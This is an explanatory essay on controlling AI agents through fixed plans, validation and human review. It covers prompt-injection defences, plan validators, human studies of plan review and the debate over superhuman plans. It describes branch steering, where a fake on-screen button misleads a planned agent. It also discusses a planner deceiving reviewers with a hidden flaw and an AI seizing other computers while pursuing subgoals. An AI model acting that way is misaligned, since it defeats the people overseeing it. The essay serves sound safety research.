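Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, when allowed five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary agent, the planned version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. UI-TARS, a smaller model, completed 24.4% of all tasks as an ordinary agent, while its planned version completed about 22% with one attempt and 29.0% with three. Extra attempts are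 harder to use outside a benchmark, because someone has to recognise which attempt worked.

The program used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues also tested a design called Fides, which calls the planner again at every step but hides untrusted results from it. Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens and was about equally successful, completing 66.7% of 60 tasks within five attempts, against 65.0% for the single program. Calling a planner repeatedly evidently adds little when untrusted results are hidden from it.

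The more a plan's branches depend on what is on the screen, the more influence they give to anyone who controls part of the screen. An attacker can't add an action to the program, but a misleading image or a fake button may cause the vision model to report something false and send the program down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They got a program to click on an advertisement that resembled a cookie banner, and none of the additional checks they tried reliably stopped such attacks without also blocking a lot of legitimate behaviour.

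### When to restore replanning

Fixing the sequence of actions in advance often limits an agent very little in routine office work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant would need to choose or order its actions based on untrusted data. The plan still needs some flexibility. If a user wants to tell her regular collaborators that she will be on holiday, the planner can't know how many there are, but it can write a loop that emails each person on a list.

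Fixing the plan in advance hurts performance more when the results determine what to do next. An assistant that answers questions from a company's databases can write a query in advance, but it can't judge whether the answer is adequate without reading it. Programming, research and most work on unfamiliar websites also require reading results along the way. Developers restore replanning for these tasks because a fixed plan often doesn't finish them.

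They don't have to restore all of it, because the planner can receive results in a form that leaves no room for instructions. In the database move, the executor could report only whether each command succeeded and how many rows each database contains. A customer who types instructions into the delivery notes can't get them into a row count. These reports would still let the planner retry a failed copy, and they would show on Saturday that the old database was still growing.

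It wouldn't show why, so the planner would have to read the logs to identify the forgotten reporting job, and logs often repeat text that outsiders have typed. The company could have an administrator read the logs instead, or let the planner read them but require the administrator's approval for any new command. A quarantined model could also read them and return the name of the responsible job from a list of known jobs, but only if someone had remembered to put the reporting job on the list.

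## Inspecting a complete plan before any step runs

An administrator can read all of a fixed plan on Friday, before anything has happened to the servers, because the plan is finite and the executor won't change it. She can also reject it without having to undo anything. If she had to approve new commands on Saturday night instead, she would be reading them under pressure while the shop was offline.

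She can also judge the steps together. For example, she can check that the plan points the shop at the new server only after the load, since doing so earlier would be disastrous. Someone who approves commands one at a time, as AutoGPT's users did, has to remember the earlier commands and guess the later ones.

Replanning weakens an earlier approval. Suppose the administrator approves plan x on Friday, and the planner then reads Saturday's logs and replaces the last three steps. The executor now runs plan x′, which shares only its first four steps with x. The administrator may have learned something about the planner from her Friday review, but she hasn't reviewed the new commands. She could review x′ too, but that adds more reading on Saturday night. Or she could approve a set of plans on Friday and let the planner choose among them, but then she has to be willing to accept the worst plan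 in the set.

A plan's effect can change even if its text doesn't. If step four runs `load.sh` and a colleague edits that file after the administrator reviews the plan, the executor runs commands she never read. Her approval has to cover every file the plan uses, and the executor should not run any file that has changed since. Vague steps cause a similar problem because they leave the executor to make decisions after the review.

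### Four checks

A reviewer can check whether the steps are permitted, whether they achieve the stated goal in a model of the situation, whether that model is right, and whether the side effects are acceptable. For the database move, a program can do some of this work:

| Check | Example | What a program can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted steps | Is every command on the approved list, with approved servers and files? | All of it, if the list is specific enough |
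| Goal reached in the model | Starting from Friday's state, do the seven steps put the shop on a complete copy of the data? | All of it, for a simple model |
| Correct model | Is the new disk big enough? Does anything else write to the old database? | It can measure the disk and list current connections, but can't rule out a job that starts on Saturday |
| Acceptable side effects | What else will have changed by Monday? | Only the effects that somebody has told it to look for |

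The first half of this review would probably miss the forgotten reporting job. In a model where only the shop writes to the old database, stopping the shop's writes guarantees a complete export. A program would correctly conclude that the plan works in the model, but the copies would still differ on Saturday.

Side effects are hard to catch because the goal usually doesn't mention them. The export puts a file with every customer's name and address on the new server, and none of the seven steps deletes it. The company could add a condition that no customer data may remain outside the databases, and a program could then test for it, but somebody has to think of the condition first.

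### How a plan validator works

AI planning researchers use programs to check whether a plan works in a model of the problem. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) describes one called VAL, which checks plans for problems written in PDDL, the standard planning language. Researchers now also use VAL on plans from language models. For example, *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) uses it to check these plans against a correct description of each problem.

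For the simplest kind of problem, a state s is a set of facts. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), a set of facts it makes true, add(a), and a set it makes false, del(a). Given a starting state s₀ and a plan a₁, …, aₙ, the validator does the following:

1. It checks that pre(aᵢ) holds in sᵢ₋₁, and rejects the plan if it doesn't.
2. It computes the next state, sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ − del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ).
3. After the last action, it checks that the goal holds in sₙ.

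In the database move, the load step's precondition is that the export is on the new server. If the planner put the load before the copy, the validator would reject the plan when it reached the load. The validator never searches for a better plan, so its work grows only in proportion to the plan's length and the size of the conditions.

Howey, Long and Fox (2005), in *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, used VAL to check plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander that failed on arrival in December 2003. One plan was to photograph a rock named "peanuts" with a stereo camera and then with a microscope. VAL rejected it because the microscope would be neither in position nor in focus. The planning software added a focusing step and an arm movement, but the new movement overlapped with the stereo photograph, which required the arm to stay still. The software then moved the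 photograph 99 seconds earlier and delayed the later steps by 66 seconds, and VAL accepted the plan.

When Howey and colleagues started the same plan with the battery near its minimum, VAL rejected it because the instruments would have used more power early in the day than the solar panels supplied. A plan is valid only for a given model and starting state, so a reviewer who gets the battery level wrong can approve a plan that fails.

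Quantities that change continuously, such as battery charge, also make validation harder. The 2003 version of VAL could guarantee an answer only if all these quantities changed linearly, or if they followed polynomials and the conditions on them involved nothing above degree two.

The validator may also have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL could accept incorrect plans. In one case, an action required a fact about two objects named OA and OB, but VAL accepted a fact about O and AOB instead. Both pairs of names spell OAOB when joined. Tests on the standard competition problems hadn't revealed this bug.

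Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote their own validator and used a theorem prover to show that it accepts exactly the plans that meet their definition of validity. The validator usually took a fraction of a second on competition problems, and never more than about five seconds. The proof doesn't cover the part that reads the input files, and users still have to accept the definition of validity, which they may not. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022), which extends the approach to actions that take time, notes that ambiguities in planning languages have led to different views of what counts as a correct plan.

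### Why no program can check every script

These validators work on lists of actions with known effects. A plan written in an ordinary programming language can be much harder to check. In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved what is now called Rice's theorem: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

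An example helps explain why. Suppose a company had a checker that could always tell whether a script would delete the invoices. Take any program p and write this script:

```
run_in_simulation(p)
delete("invoices")
```

The simulation keeps p away from the real files, so the script deletes the invoices only if p eventually finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so the checker can't exist.

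People can still check a particular script despite the theorem. An administrator who knows what each command does can see at once that seven commands without a loop contain no instruction to delete the invoices. The company can also restrict the plan language, require a proof with each script, or use a checker that rejects some harmless scripts because it can't establish that they are safe. All of these options rule out some useful plans.

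### How well people judge plans

People have to do most of the checking of the model and the side effects. Two experiments suggest that they often judge plans poorly, although neither tested experts on their own systems.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 online participants to work with an assistant based on GPT-3.5. The six simulated tasks included exchanging currency, booking flights and setting an alarm. The researchers chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. Some participants could edit the plan before it ran, some could approve or correct each action during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

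These are the shares of runs that ended with a correct result:

| Task | Neither | Edit the plan | Correct the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences between the averages weren't statistically significant, but the individual tasks are informative. The currency task required two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction. Splitting the step would have fixed the plan, yet few participants who could edit it got a correct result. Among those who couldn't edit it, 80% to 89% said they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. A simple program that counted the transactions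 in each step could probably have caught the mistake.

Editing also made good plans worse. The three correct plans fell from 5 on a five-point quality scale to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. This led to significantly more failures in the alarm task.

Reviewing a plan can't reveal bad decisions that the executor makes later. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant then often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The plan left that choice open, so participants could correct it only during execution.

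He and colleagues found no evidence that editing plans made people better at judging which ones to trust. Their measure is somewhat harsh because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The assistant's plan for the credit card task was imperfect, yet it completed the task correctly 78% of the time without help. The participants also had little at stake, since they earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. An administrator whose job depends on the database would probably read the plan more carefully.

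*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025) tested whether people can tell which plans will help them. The researchers gave 126 people up to 300 maths and trivia questions, with two plans from language models for each question. Participants chose the plan they expected to be more helpful, then received one of the two at random and followed it using a calculator or a web search. The researchers measured speed and accuracy over 4,388 attempts, adjusting for differences in skill.

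The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. People did about equally well with the plans they had chosen and the ones they had rejected, so the mismatch between preference and helpfulness wasn't just a matter of personal taste. They tended to prefer shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. These features were weak predictors of whether a maths plan would help, although shorter trivia plans did help somewhat.

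Some flaws appeared only when people carried out the plan. One question was where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. People preferred a plan that used a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The rejected plan used two smaller searches and always led to the right answer. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and a language-model agent and found that most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly.

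This is good evidence that people can't easily predict how well a plan will work by reading it, at least when the steps leave much of the work to them. It is weaker evidence about whether they would notice a dangerous plan, because the researchers had screened the plans for quality, and choosing between two reasonable plans is harder than spotting a command that deletes the invoices. Balepur and colleagues also found that reward models, which score outputs when developers train language models, favoured the preferred plans over the helpful ones, so training may select for plans that win approval.

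### Plans too complex to check

Yudkowsky objects to relying on inspection because he thinks humans could not understand a plan powerful enough to matter. In his 2021 exchange with Shah, he described a superintelligence that builds nanomachines by sending megabytes of instructions to tiny manipulators, which put trillions of atoms in place. No human could check what all those instructions were for.

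Yudkowsky made the argument more general in 2022. He argued that if people can't already carry out a pivotal act, a plan for one must use facts that the AI has discovered and they don't know. They therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. Similarly, he argued, someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still have no idea why cold air comes out, because he wouldn't know the physics it depends on. Yudkowsky concluded that if people can fully understand an AI's plans in a domain in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain.

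The plan is hard to inspect mainly because it is hard to understand, not because it is long. At one byte per second, a person could read a one-megabyte plan in about twelve days and still not know what the molecules would do in someone's lungs. A program could confirm that every instruction is permitted, and simulate the result if chemists had an accurate enough model. But the plan is valuable because it uses chemistry that isn't in anyone's model, so the reviewer can't check the model or foresee the side effects.

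Soares raised a different problem. A plan to build a laboratory, run experiments, and use the results to decide what to build next is easy to read, but approving it means trusting the AI's future thinking. This objection doesn't apply to a plan that fixes every step in advance, although such a plan for inventing nanotechnology might be impossible to write.

In a forum discussion about the same example, one commenter worried that an AI might produce a booby trap that looks like a plan for nanomachines. He thought there would be a further danger even if people could reliably tell the two apart. Finding a plan that needs new scientific insights may require a system that sets itself subgoals, such as learning more about boron chemistry, and the system might take over other computers to pursue one of them before anyone sees a plan. Inspecting the finished plan would then be too late, so the company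 also has to control what the planner can do while it is planning.

### When checking is easier than finding

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that checking a plan can be much easier than finding one. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete in general, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. But *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* shows that once someone has written out the steps and the states they lead to, checking that each step is legal takes only polynomial time. A weak reviewer can therefore sometimes verify a plan she could not have found herself.

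The advantage of inspecting a plan before it runs disappears if the plan is too long to read. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, give the example of a binary counter with one action for each bit. Counting to 16 with five bits takes 16 actions, but counting to 2⁴⁰ with 41 bits takes about 1.1 trillion. A reviewer could still understand that plan as a short loop, but Bäckström and Jonsson show that long plans are unlikely, in general, to have short descriptions from which the individual steps can be recovered efficiently.

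A plan can also be hard to check when its actions have indirect effects, even if it is short and its steps are exact. In some problems about combining web services, changing one fact forces changes to others through a set of general rules. *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (2014) proves that checking a fixed sequence of actions in these problems is Π₂ᵖ-complete, so researchers believe no polynomial-time method exists for it.

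Some critics argue that checking a solution isn't generally easier than finding one. It's easy to write a program that halts, for example, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts. The usual answer is that a reviewer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a simpler one.

The administrator can also ask for evidence that makes the plan easier to check. Showing that 8,633 is the product of two primes takes some searching, but it is much easier given the factors, 89 and 97. Similarly, a planner could attach the disk sizes, the expected row counts and a list of everything that connects to the old database, so that she could confirm each item instead of investigating from scratch.

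Sending plans back works less well when the planner is trying to deceive the reviewer, because the planner needs only one well-hidden flaw and the reviewer has to search the whole plan for it. A second AI could help by searching for flaws, since a person can often confirm a specific problem once it is pointed out. But if the second AI finds nothing, the reviewer can't easily tell whether the plan is safe or the flaw is too well hidden.

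Checking a plan is therefore most clearly easier than finding one when the plan is short and exact, and its steps have direct effects that the reviewer can predict. The database move is such a plan. The company can also rehearse the script on a copy of the data, which would reveal a full disk, though perhaps not the reporting job. Shah's claim that people raise the level of intelligence a planner needs to cause a catastrophe is most plausible for plans like this.

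Reviewers who don't understand a plan can sometimes test it instead. Chemists may not be able to judge a recommended compound from its formula, but they can make a small amount and test it on cells. Yudkowsky's nanomachines are much harder to test safely, because even a small test could release something that copies itself. A reviewer who rejects every plan she can neither understand nor safely test would have to reject the nanomachine plan, even if it would have worked.
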